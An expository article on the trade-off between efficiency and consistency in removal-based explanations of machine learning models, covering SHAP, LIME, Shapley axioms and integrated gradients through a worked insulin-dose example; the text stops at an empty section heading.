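# Consistency and efficiency in explanations of a fixed machine learning model

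## What consistency and efficiency ask of an explanation

A trained machine learning model turns input features, such as the results of a patient's tests, into an output, such as a dose. In a deep neural network, this calculation has far too many steps for a person to follow. Researchers in explainable AI therefore explain a model after it has been trained, using a small, readable function that stands in for it. Efficiency requires this function to match the model exactly at the input the user is asking about. Consistency requires the same function to serve for every input, so that a user who has learned it can keep relying on it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) proved in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that no method can in general meet both requirements and also keep its explanations simple.

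The name "efficiency" comes from cooperative game theory, where a division of a payoff among players is efficient if the shares add up to the whole payoff. It does not refer to computing speed. Papers on explanations also call this property local accuracy or completeness.

### Removing features and recording the output

The theorem is about removal-based explanations, which are made by removing features from an input and observing how the model's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) named this family and identified 26 existing methods that belong to it. Two of the most widely used are LIME and SHAP. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the original model's outputs around one prediction. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017),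 divides the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

The method starts from one fixed input, keeps some of its features and removes the rest. A mask is the record of which features it kept. The method runs the model on the masked input, records the output, and repeats this for other masks. The result is a table that pairs each mask with its output. The method then condenses the table into something a person can read, usually one number per feature.

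Covert and colleagues describe every such method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarizes the results. The behaviour is most often the prediction itself, though some methods measure how wrong the prediction is, for one case or over a whole dataset. Since the three choices are independent, any removal technique can go with any summary technique, and they built more than 60 new methods in their experiments by combining the choices in new ways.

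Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so removed features need replacement values. The easiest choice is a baseline value, such as zero, a grey pixel or the feature's average in the population. If x is the input, S the set of kept features, T the set of removed features and r the baseline, then the model's output for the mask is f(x_S, r_T), where the kept features have their own values and the removed ones have their baseline values.

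The alternative is to fill the gap with many different values, taken from other cases in the data, and average the outputs. The values X_T can be drawn from all cases, regardless of the kept features, which gives the average of f(x_S, X_T). Or they can be drawn only from cases that share the kept values, X_S = x_S, which gives the average of f(X) over those cases.

The way we fill in a removed feature can greatly change the Shapley values. Suppose a model receives the same blood reading twice, in two units of measurement, and uses only the first. It advises 4 units of insulin for one patient and 1 unit on average across patients. Now remove the first reading and keep the second. If we average the model's output over all patients, regardless of the second reading, the output drops to 1. If we average only over patients with the same second reading, their first reading is also the same, so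 the output stays at 4. Under the first method, Shapley values assign the whole difference of 3 units to the reading the model uses. Under the second, they assign 1.5 units to each reading. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two averages agree only when the features are independent, and that otherwise they lead to different Shapley values.

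Covert and colleagues prefer the average conditional on the kept features, arguing that it alone fits the standard axioms of probability. But it is hard to compute, and it can credit a feature that the model never uses, as in the example of the two readings, which is awkward if the aim is to learn what the model does. The conflict between efficiency and consistency arises under either rule, but even an exact explanation is exact only for the model combined with a particular removal rule.

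The same problem takes a different form in text. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how small language models learn from large ones, masks words in a prompt and describes the usual technique of replacing each removed word with a placeholder token. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that read rows of a table as text, removes the whole entry, such as "Age: 50". Masking a single digit could leave "Age: 0", and the model's response to a nonsensical age would be weak evidence of how much age matters.

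### Why n features give 2^n outputs

A removal-based method treats the model as a function of yes-or-no variables, even when the features can take any real value. Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 11.2, a body mass index of 31.5 and an age of 58, and the baselines are 5.5, 25 and 50. A method that uses these baselines runs the model only on triples in which each feature is either at the patient's value or at its baseline. Three features therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outputs, and n features give 2^n. The count is the same if the method averages instead, because it runs the model many times for each mask but combines the results into one number.

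Zhang and colleagues code a kept feature as +1 and a removed one as −1, so for one fixed input the model becomes a function f from {−1, +1}^n to the real numbers. They insist that this is an accurate description of removal-based methods, not a simplification. They are right about the methods, but f does not fully describe the model. The table for this patient has no row for a glucose reading of 9, so a doctor cannot use it to look up a slightly milder case.

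Even so, the table soon outgrows any reader. An image cut into 16 regions has 65,536 masks, and a sentence of 20 words has more than a million. This is why a method needs the last step, the summary. Some methods summarise by naming a small set of influential features. SHAP and LIME, which matter more for the present question, return a linear function of the mask:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

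Here zᵢ is 1 if the method keeps feature i and 0 if it removes it, φᵢ is the weight of that feature, and φ₀ is a constant. For the 20-word sentence, this summary replaces about a million model outputs with 21 numbers. Lundberg and Lee explicitly treated the summary as a model, with an output for every mask and not only for the one the user asked about. One can ask whether an explanation holds for other masks only if it gives an output for them.

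### The two definitions

Zhang and colleagues begin with the readable class, written G, a set of functions that count as simple enough to understand. They stipulate which functions belong to it. G may contain all linear functions, or also functions with terms for pairs of features, but the definition includes no test of whether a person can read them. Ribeiro and colleagues used an earlier version of this idea in LIME, where they also measure each function's complexity, for example by the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, since a linear function with a thousand weights is hardly readable. Zhang and colleagues distinguish only between functions in G and functions outside it. The model f that needs explaining is outside G, because a model inside G could serve as its own explanation.

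An explanation algorithm takes a model f and an input x and returns a member of G. Write Alg(f, x) for the function it returns, and call that function, g, the explanation function. The two demands are then:

- Alg is consistent with respect to f if Alg(f, x) is the same function for every input x.
- g is efficient with respect to f at x if g(x) = f(x).

A consistent explanation uses the same function across inputs, but the function's output can vary. For example, it may give 4 at one input and 3 at another.

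Consistency is a property of an algorithm across all inputs, while efficiency is a property of one explanation function at one input. An algorithm is efficient everywhere if Alg(f, x)(x) = f(x) for each x, and it can use a different function for each x. Either property is easy to achieve alone, even with an algorithm that explains nothing. An algorithm that returns the zero function for every input is perfectly consistent. One that returns the model's output at x as a constant function is efficient at every x, and no function is easier to read. Getting both properties from the same readable function is harder.

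In the removal-based setting, the inputs in these definitions are masks. The method first fixes a patient, so consistency requires one explanation function for all 2^n ways of keeping or removing that patient's features. Another patient can have a different explanation function, because their test values produce a different table and so, in this framework, a different f. This is much weaker than requiring one explanation of the model for all possible patients.

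The consistency that conflicts with efficiency concerns a fixed model where only the input changes, but other papers use the word for different properties. Lundberg and Lee use it to compare two models. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, then the weight of that feature must not fall. SHAP satisfies this condition but still returns different functions for different inputs of a single model. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) measures consistency as how well explanations agree between copies of one neural network trained from different random seeds. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, call robustness to such retraining "stability". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses "consistency" only for getting the same explanation when one repeats the calculation on the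 same input.

### A doctor, three signs and a dose of insulin

Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem with a doctor who treats a diabetic patient with the help of an AI system. The patient tests positive for three signs, A, B and C. The system recommends 4 units of insulin, and the explanation gives the signs weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor then asks about a patient who has A and B but not C. The system recommends 3 units, and the explanation gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each.

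The story gives only two of the eight outputs in the table below. The other six were added for this text and are not from the paper. With these six outputs, the weights in the story are Shapley values, which average what each sign adds over all possible orders of adding the signs.

| Signs kept | Model's dose | Dose according to the first explanation | Shapley weights when these signs are the input |
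|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | none |
| A | 1 | 1 | A 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | B 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | C 3 |
| A, B | 3 | 2 | A 1.5, B 1.5 |
| A, C | 3 | 3 | A 0.5, C 2.5 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | B 0.5, C 2.5 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 4 | A 1, B 1, C 2 |

The weights in the last column add up to the model's dose in every row, so each explanation is efficient at its own mask. (A removed sign gets a weight of zero, a rule Lundberg and Lee call missingness.) But the eight rows have eight different explanation functions. The weight of A is 1 when A is the only sign, 1.5 with B, 0.5 with C, and 1 with both. SHAP is therefore efficient on this table but not consistent.

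Why does the doctor expect 2 units for A and B? Because the first explanation is a function and not just a list of three weights. Let a, b and c be 1 for a sign the patient has and 0 for a sign the patient lacks. The explanation function is then

g = a + b + 2c

and with a = b = 1 and c = 0 it gives 2. (In the coding with +1 and −1 the same function is 2 + a/2 + b/2 + c. It is still linear, and it still gives 2 when c is −1.) The model's dose is 3.

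A doctor who subtracts C's whole weight of 2 takes off one unit too many. The weight is an average over several situations, and removing C from the full set of signs lowers the output by only 4 − 3 = 1. Even a careful reader could make this mistake, because Lundberg and Lee describe local explanation methods as trying to keep g close to the model at masks near the original one, and a mask that drops a single sign is as near as another mask can be. But SHAP guarantees only an exact match at the original mask.

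The third column shows that the first explanation matches the model in six of the eight rows and is off by only one unit in the other two, where the patient has C alone or A and B together. These errors occur because a function with one weight per sign cannot represent how the signs interact in the model. A and B reinforce each other, since the dose is 1 unit for either alone and 3 for both together. C overlaps with both A and B. For example, when B is absent, a patient with C needs 3 units whether or not A is present.

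The example also depends on what removing a sign means. If the baseline for each sign is a negative test, the row for A and B describes a patient who lacks C, which is the case the doctor asked about. The eight masks then correspond to the eight possible patients, and the explanation changes from one patient to the next. If removal means averaging over other patients' results, the same row describes a patient whose test for C has not come back, and the table does not directly answer the doctor's question.

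The doctor could try weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 for A, B and C instead. These give 4 units for the full set and 3 for A and B together, which corrects the original mistake. But they also give 1.5 units for A alone, where the model gives 1, and 1 unit for C alone, where the model gives 3. In total, the new weights are wrong in five of the eight rows, while the original explanation is wrong in two.

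## Why a readable explanation cannot have both

No other choice of weights would make the doctor's explanation exact for the whole table. In any linear function, the dose for no signs plus the dose for all three signs equals the dose for A and B plus the dose for C alone, because each sum contains every sign's weight once and the constant twice. The model's doses give 0 + 4 = 4 for the first sum and 3 + 3 = 6 for the second. The errors of any linear function on these four rows must therefore add up to at least 2 units, so at least one of them is half a unit or more.

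Zhang and colleagues prove, in a theorem they call the impossible trinity, that an explanation from any readable class must have some error when the model is outside that class.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem and its proof first appeared in *Consistent and Truthful Interpretation with Fourier Analysis* (Zhang, He and Yuan, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper. Let F be a set of models that contains the readable class G and at least one model outside it. Then for any explanation algorithm there is a model f in F for which the algorithm either is not consistent or returns an inefficient explanation function at some input. The proof is short:

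1. Pick any model f that is in F but not in G.
2. Suppose the algorithm is consistent for f. It then returns one function g for every input, and g is in G, because an explanation algorithm returns only readable functions.
3. Suppose g is also efficient at every input, so that g(x) = f(x) for every x.
4. Two functions with the same output at every input are the same function, so g = f. But g is in G and f is not, which is a contradiction.

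So g must differ from f at some input. The theorem establishes only that one troublesome model exists, but the proof works for any f outside G. The proof does not use masks, neural networks, or the assumption that the functions in G are simple, so G could be any set of functions that leaves out f.

Consistency and efficiency do not conflict when the model is itself in the class. Zhang and colleagues tried LIME, SHAP and five other methods on the linear function x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4, and every method gave the right output at all eight masks. When they added terms to the function for the three pairs of features, LIME's linear function was wrong at all eight.

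### Three ways out

The contradiction disappears if we give up any one of the three demands. One option is to let g change with the input, as SHAP does on the insulin table.

Another option is to keep one function and accept some errors, with some choice about where they fall. The function 1 + a + b + c gives the model's dose for all three signs and for each pair, so it correctly answers the doctor's original question and any other about removing a single sign, but it is wrong in the remaining four rows. This works for any number of features n, because a linear function has n + 1 numbers to set, and the full mask and the n masks that drop one feature give n + 1 outputs to match. The theorem applies only when one function must match the model on all 2^n masks.

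The last option is to enlarge the readable class. If G also contains terms for pairs of signs, then

g = a + b + 3c + ab − ac − bc

matches all eight rows of the insulin table, and it is both consistent and efficient. The reader now has to follow six terms instead of three. A model with interactions among more features needs more terms, and in the limit the explanation is simply the model.

Zhang and colleagues take this enlargement to an extreme in an appendix. They imagine an infinitely large language model, trained without error on unlimited text and aligned to be perfectly truthful, and argue that it would be readable, consistent and efficient because it would serve as its own explanation. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only models outside the readable class. But they assume that the model is readable, and perfect knowledge and honesty would not make its calculation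 short enough for a person to follow.

### How much the theorem tells us

The theorem is easy to prove and may add nothing to the definitions. An explanation that is consistent, and efficient at every input, must be f itself, and the setup excludes f from the readable class.

Other researchers have made the same point without this formal framework. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, argued that an explanation only approximates a model's reasoning and so loses information by definition. It therefore called it unproductive to keep producing counterexamples to explanation methods. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) treats it as a general principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from the model on some inputs. That is too strong, because a large network can compute a simple function, which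 a short formula can match on every input. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the function is readable, however complicated the network that computes it.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not measure how large the conflict is. Suppose an image is divided into 16 regions, and a model is linear on all but one of the 65,536 possible masks, where its output is off by a thousandth. The theorem applies equally to this model and to a deep network with many interactions, although a user of the first model would never notice the error.

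How much an error matters also depends on how often the input occurs. If all eight combinations of signs are equally common, the explanation a + b + 2c is wrong for a quarter of patients. In a clinic where half the patients have only A and B, it is wrong for at least half of all patients, though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proves more generally that a modest shift in the data towards a region where the explanation fails exposes its hidden error.

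### Putting a size on the conflict

The half unit at the start of this argument is the smallest worst-case error that a linear function can have on the insulin table. The function 0.5 + a + b + 2c achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly half a unit in every row. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that however well a readable explanation fits around one input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least this minimum.

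Zhang and colleagues also count the masks at which an explanation is wrong. Write x, y and z for the three signs in the coding with +1 and −1. The model's dose minus the dose from a + b + 2c is then

(1 + xy − xz − yz) / 4

This difference has four terms and is non-zero at two masks. An uncertainty principle for functions of yes-or-no variables requires the number of terms times the number of masks where the function is non-zero to be at least 2^n. Here the product is 4 × 2 = 8, which is exactly the minimum for n = 3. For a sentence of 20 words, an explanation that differs from the model in 100 terms must be wrong at more than 10,000 of the roughly one million masks.

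Their Theorem 4 combines error and inconsistency in one inequality. It applies when the masks are divided into groups, called cells, and each cell has its own readable function gᵢ, for example a least-squares fit to the outputs in that cell. The average of these functions is ḡ, and the readable function with the least error over all masks is g†. The distance between two functions f and g on cell i, written ‖f − g‖ᵢ, is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at the masks in that cell, with each square multiplied by 1/2^n. When the sum runs over all masks, the distance is written ‖f − g‖.

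The total error is the sum of ‖f − gᵢ‖ᵢ over the cells. The total disagreement is the sum of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖ᵢ, which is zero if every cell uses the same function. The theorem is:

total error + total disagreement ≥ ‖f − g†‖

The derivation starts from the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

1. In each cell, going from f to ḡ by way of gᵢ is a detour, so ‖f − gᵢ‖ᵢ + ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖ᵢ ≥ ‖f − ḡ‖ᵢ.
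2. Adding this up over the cells shows that total error plus total disagreement is at least the sum of the average's cell errors, ‖f − ḡ‖ᵢ.
3. That sum is at least the overall error ‖f − ḡ‖. The square of the overall error is the sum of the squared cell errors, and for non-negative numbers (p + q)² is never less than p² + q².
4. The average ḡ is itself readable, so its overall error is at least that of g†, the best readable function.

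The last step holds for linear functions because an average of linear functions is linear. The step would fail if the readable class allowed only two non-zero weights, because the average of two readable functions could then have four.

If total error and total disagreement are both zero, the inequality implies that f equals g†, so f is readable. Theorem 1 therefore follows from Theorem 4 in this setting. Theorem 1 gives the same result for the model with one slightly wrong mask and a model full of interactions, but the bound in Theorem 4 is tiny for the first and large for the second.

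### The bound on the insulin table

Split the table into the four rows without C and the four rows with C, and weight each row by 1/8. The least-squares explanations are

without C: −0.25 + 1.5a + 1.5b + 2c

with C: 0.75 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 2c

and their average is 0.25 + a + b + 2c.

| Signs kept | Model's dose | Dose from the cell's own explanation | Dose from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
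| A | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| A, B | 3 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| C | 3 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| A, C | 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| B, C | 3 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| A, B, C | 4 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Each cell's own explanation is off by a quarter of a unit in every row, which gives an error of 0.177 per cell and 0.354 in total. Each explanation is 0.25 away from the average on its own cell, so the total disagreement is 0.5. Total error and total disagreement add up to 0.854. The average has an error of 0.306 in each cell, or 0.612 in total. Its overall error is 0.433, the least that any linear explanation can achieve on this table. The inequality therefore holds by a comfortable margin.

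These numbers also show a mistake in the paper. The printed proof stops after the second step above, and the last line of the theorem's statement supplies the rest of the argument by treating the sum of g†'s cell errors as equal to its overall error. In this example, where the average and g† are the same function, the sum is 0.612 and the overall error is 0.433.

The same line also assumes that the average's cell errors add up to at least as much as those of g†, which can be false. Suppose a model outputs 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and its four masks have equal weight. One cell contains the mask with both signs, and the other contains the remaining three masks. If both cells use −1/3 + 2a/3 + 2b/3, the average is that same function, and its cell errors add up to 0.289. Those of the best linear function, g† = −1/4 + a/2 + b/2, add up to 0.342. The theorem still holds despite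 both mistakes, because it needs only the overall error of the best function, which is 0.25.

Squared distances describe the insulin table more exactly. The squared errors of the two cell explanations add up to 0.0625 and their squared disagreements add up to 0.125. Together they make 0.1875, which is the squared error before the split (0.433²). This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because after a least-squares fit the remaining error in a cell is at right angles to every linear function on that cell. Splitting the table by C therefore cuts the squared error to a third, and the other two thirds become disagreement between the explanations.

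However, the disagreement depends partly on the weight given to C, which is arbitrary. C never varies within a cell, so changing its weight doesn't affect the fit as long as the constant changes to match. A weight of 2 in both explanations minimizes their total disagreement at 0.5. A weight of 0 in both raises the total to 1.5, although each explanation still gives the same doses in its own cell.

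The eight Shapley explanations are even further from the bound. They have no error at their own masks, so their total disagreement must be at least 0.433. It is actually about 3.18, partly because absent signs get zero weight, which makes the explanations differ more.

The best single explanation has an error of 0.433 and no disagreement. This meets the bound exactly, so no way of dividing the table can give a lower sum of the two. But the sum weights error and disagreement equally, and the theorem does not require a user to do the same. For a doctor who asks about one patient and never reuses the answer, disagreement between explanations does not matter, and an explanation that is exact for that patient is better.

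## The case for exactness at the input being explained

When the model recommends 4 units of insulin, someone has to decide whether to inject them. Defenders of efficiency see an explanation as an account of that one dose. The model would recommend 0 units for a patient with none of the three signs, so the explanation divides all 4 units among A, B and C. If the parts added up to 3.5, half a unit of the dose would be unexplained.

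In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe attribution as assigning blame or credit for an output to the input features. Blaming something involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, so they measure the output from a baseline. They call efficiency "completeness" and treat it as a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive. They argue that it matters most when people use the output as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from customers' credit features. If a customer pays 300 more than the baseline premium, the attributions in a complete explanation add up to 300.

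Because the weights add up to the change in output, they also have the same unit as the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that we can therefore treat each weight as a share of that change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly says that completeness gives meaning to a weight's size and sign. Without completeness, we could double every weight and keep the same ranking of features, but a weight of 2 would no longer stand for 2 units of insulin.

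On this view, weights can reasonably change from one input to the next. A patient with only A and B gets a different dose, so there is a different amount to divide.

### Shapley's rule and its axioms

Many divisions add up to 4, including one that gives all 4 units to A. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's payoff among members who contribute unequally. To apply it to a model, let v(S) be the output when the method keeps only the features in S, minus the output when it keeps none. The weight of feature i is then

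φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket is the amount that i adds to S. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the sum is the same average over orders that gave the weights in the insulin table.

Three signs can be added in six orders. A adds 1 unit in each of the two orders where it comes first, 2 in the order B, A, C, 0 in the order C, A, B, and 1 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The total is 6, so A's average is 1. By symmetry, B's average is also 1. C adds 3 units when it comes first, 2 when it comes second and 1 when it comes last, so its average is 2.

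Shapley derived the rule from axioms, which textbooks now usually state as four:

- Efficiency: the weights add up to v of the full set.
- Symmetry: two features have the same weight if they add the same amount to every set of other features.
- Null feature: a feature that never changes the output has a weight of zero.
- Additivity: if one model's output is the sum of two others', each feature's weight is the sum of its weights in those two models.

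No other rule satisfies all four axioms. In the formula that reproduces the whole insulin table, a + b + 3c + ab − ac − bc, C never affects the term ab, so it gets no share of that term. A and B affect it in the same way, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share is ½. The same argument splits every term equally among its signs, and additivity lets us add up the shares. A gets 1 + ½ − ½ = 1, and C gets 3 − ½ − ½ = 2. Every table has exactly one formula of this kind, so the axioms determine the shares for any table.

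Lundberg and Lee base SHAP on a different uniqueness theorem, which Peyton Young proved in 1985. Young's theorem replaces additivity with the condition that a feature's weight must not fall if its contributions stay the same or rise. Lundberg and Lee state that this condition, efficiency, and zero weight for missing features together determine the Shapley values, and that Young's remaining axiom, symmetry, is redundant.

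But the case for Shapley values rests on symmetry as well as exactness. Suppose we always add the signs in the order A, B, C and give each a weight equal to what it adds. The weights are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. Missing signs get zero, and a sign's weight cannot fall when all its contributions rise, because the weight is one of those contributions. This rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but it gives B twice as much weight as A even though the two signs are interchangeable in the model.

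### A law for the changing weights

The model's formula also shows why A's weight changes between the rows of the insulin table. Without C, the model is a + b + ab, so A gets 1 + ½ = 1.5. Without B, it is a + 3c − ac, so A gets 1 − ½ = 0.5.

These changes follow a law that the economist Roger Myerson called balanced contributions, under which removing C changes A's weight by exactly as much as removing A changes C's. Removing C from the full set raises A from 1 to 1.5, and removing A raises C from 2 to 2.5. The law also holds for A and B, where removing either sign lowers the other's weight from 1 to 0.5. The changes are equal because A and C have equal shares of every term they have in common, and removing either one removes those terms.

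Myerson also showed that this law and efficiency together determine the Shapley values. Suppose we know the weights for every pair of signs and want those for the full set. By the law, A's weight minus C's must equal A's weight without C minus C's weight without A, which is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. For A and B the difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The three weights must also add up to 4, so A and B each get 1 and C gets 2.

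Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found in 1989 that a single function, the potential, generates all these weights. It gives every set of signs a number, starting with zero for the empty set, and a sign's weight is the drop in the potential when that sign leaves. The drops for each set must add up to its dose, which determines the numbers in order from smaller sets to larger ones. The potential is 1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. If P is the potential of A and B together, each drop is P − 1. The two drops must add up to 3, so P is 2.5. The same calculation gives 3.5 for A and C, 3.5 for B and C, and 4.5 for all three signs. A's weight in the full set is then 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, and C's is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.

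So the eight explanations of the insulin table all come from one function, although no two of them are the same. This answers the complaint that the weights change arbitrarily. It does not get around the impossibility theorem, because the potential here is

a + b + 3c + (ab − ac − bc) / 2

which is the model's own formula with each coefficient divided by the number of signs in its term. It has as many terms as the model, and anyone able to read it could read the model instead.

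### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

Shapley values also have a second description, in which the explanation function is a fit to the whole table. Lundberg and Lee use it in KernelSHAP, their method for estimating the values by linear regression. The regression gives a mask that keeps k of the n features the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. The denominator is zero for the empty mask and the full mask, so these two have infinite weight, and the fit must match the model there exactly. In practice the program imposes the two matches as constraints and fits the remaining masks as well as it can.

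With three signs, the six masks in between each have a weight of 1/3. The function a + b + 2c differs from the model by 1 at two of these masks, so its squared errors add up to 2. No other coefficients that add up to 4 give a smaller total. For example, coefficients of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 give a total of 5.

As the number of features grows, masks that keep about half of them get less weight. With ten features, a mask that keeps five has one seventieth of the weight of a mask that keeps nine, but a mask that keeps only one has the same weight as one that keeps nine. LIME instead gives more weight to masks near the original input. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as heuristic, because they do not in general produce Shapley values and can violate efficiency. The drawback of the Shapley weights is that, apart from the exact match at the full mask, they do not favour masks near the input being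 explained.

### Integrated gradients

The same demand for exactness leads to a different method if features can change gradually. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The gradient at the input alone can miss a feature's effect. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the output's entire change from its value at the baseline x = 0.

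Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the effects along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, and α is the fraction of the path travelled. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution to x is ½ × 2 = 1, the full change in the model's output.

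The weights usually, but not always, add up to F(x) − F(x′). Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that the original completeness claim, which covers any continuous model with a gradient almost everywhere, is false in general. Completeness can fail when the straight path runs along a kink. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where x₁ = x₂, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that line. Completeness holds if the model is continuously differentiable everywhere.

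Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorem. Among methods that add up gradients along a single path, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values also satisfy their axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed. The two methods can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) again, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole unit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values assign half a unit to each feature, because the output is zero until both are present.

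Both answers are exact, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes no sense because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. In practice, integrated gradients requires 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas exact Shapley values require the model's output for every mask, and some masked inputs may be unlike anything in the training data.

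### When an exact explanation cannot answer what-if questions

The main objection is that people want to know what would happen if an input changed, and exactness at the input may not help with that. Suppose two models calculate a dose from a single glucose reading. Both give 0 units at the baseline reading of 5 and 4 units at the patient's reading of 10. Around 10, however, a higher reading raises the dose in one model and lowers it in the other. Any complete method gives the reading a weight of 4 − 0 = 4 in both models, so a doctor who sees only the weight cannot tell whether the dose would rise or fall if the reading went up.

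Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Its conditions are:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's weight depends only on its own function.
- The user wants to know how the output behaves when one continuous feature moves within a fixed distance of its present value.
- The baseline gives some probability to values of that feature beyond this distance.
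- The set of possible models is rich enough. It must contain every function that shows the behaviour in question near the input and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet this condition.

Suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours the model shows near the input, such as rising or falling. Each behaviour has a lowest chance of being recognised correctly across all models that show it, and by the theorem these two chances add up to at most 1, the total a coin flip achieves. In the proof, the model keeps the required behaviour near the input but changes further away, so that its average over the baseline can take any value. By completeness, the attribution can then take any value too.

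This theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements. The theorem covers only the version of SHAP that fills in removed features regardless of the kept ones, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for the other version.

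A worst case over all possible models might not reflect the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and explained 20 test cases per network. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at nearby points, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence against exactness in particular, because each feature was a single pixel and methods without completeness failed as well.

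The theorem does not cover the doctor's question about removing C. A sign in the table is either present or absent, so it has no range of nearby values, and Bilodeau and colleagues claim an extension only to discrete features with more than a few values. Still, the doctor has the same difficulty. The model a + b + 2c gives the same dose as the insulin model when all three signs are present, and it has the same Shapley values, so the doctor cannot distinguish the two models from the explanation. Yet without C, its dose is 2 units instead of 3.

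### Which models make a local explanation informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what a user must already know about a model to learn more from an explanation of one prediction than from the prediction alone. They start with the set of models that the user considers possible. The prediction rules out some of them, and the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation informative if the set of models left after it is strictly less complex than the set left after the prediction alone. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels at randomly drawn points.

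SHAP is informative if the model is a decision tree whose depth has a known limit and one measures complexity with enough points, but not if the tree may have any depth. The proof for deep trees relies on how SHAP values are computed. They depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the case being explained. A deep tree can fit any finite number of new cases in regions small enough to avoid all those inputs, and still have the required average.

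The same negative result holds for sums of single-feature functions when each function is a tree of any depth, even though SHAP recovers each function's contribution exactly in such a model. The contribution applies to only one value of the feature, and in continuous data a new case almost never has the same value.

Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that one cannot deduce any tangible information from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. Efficiency means that the prediction minus the sum of the SHAP values is the model's average output, so the user learns this average even for a deep tree. The complexity measure does not reflect this information, because deep trees with a fixed average can fit random labels as well as those without one. The proof also concerns new cases drawn at random, while a masked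 input shares feature values with the original by construction. SHAP values therefore constrain the outputs for masked inputs, but only loosely. With three signs and a known dose of 4, they give three equations for the other seven outputs.

Günther and colleagues find a similar pattern for gradients. A gradient and the prediction together determine a linear model completely, but a gradient is not informative if the model may be any differentiable function. It becomes informative again if the model's gradients are bounded and cannot change too fast. If the gradients are only known to be bounded, the explanation is not informative by itself, but it becomes informative if the developer guarantees that it changes only slowly within some distance of the input. A rule that guarantees the same label throughout a region is informative even for trees of any depth. In both cases the extra information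 comes from a guarantee about nearby inputs, which is a local form of consistency.

### Division and forecasting

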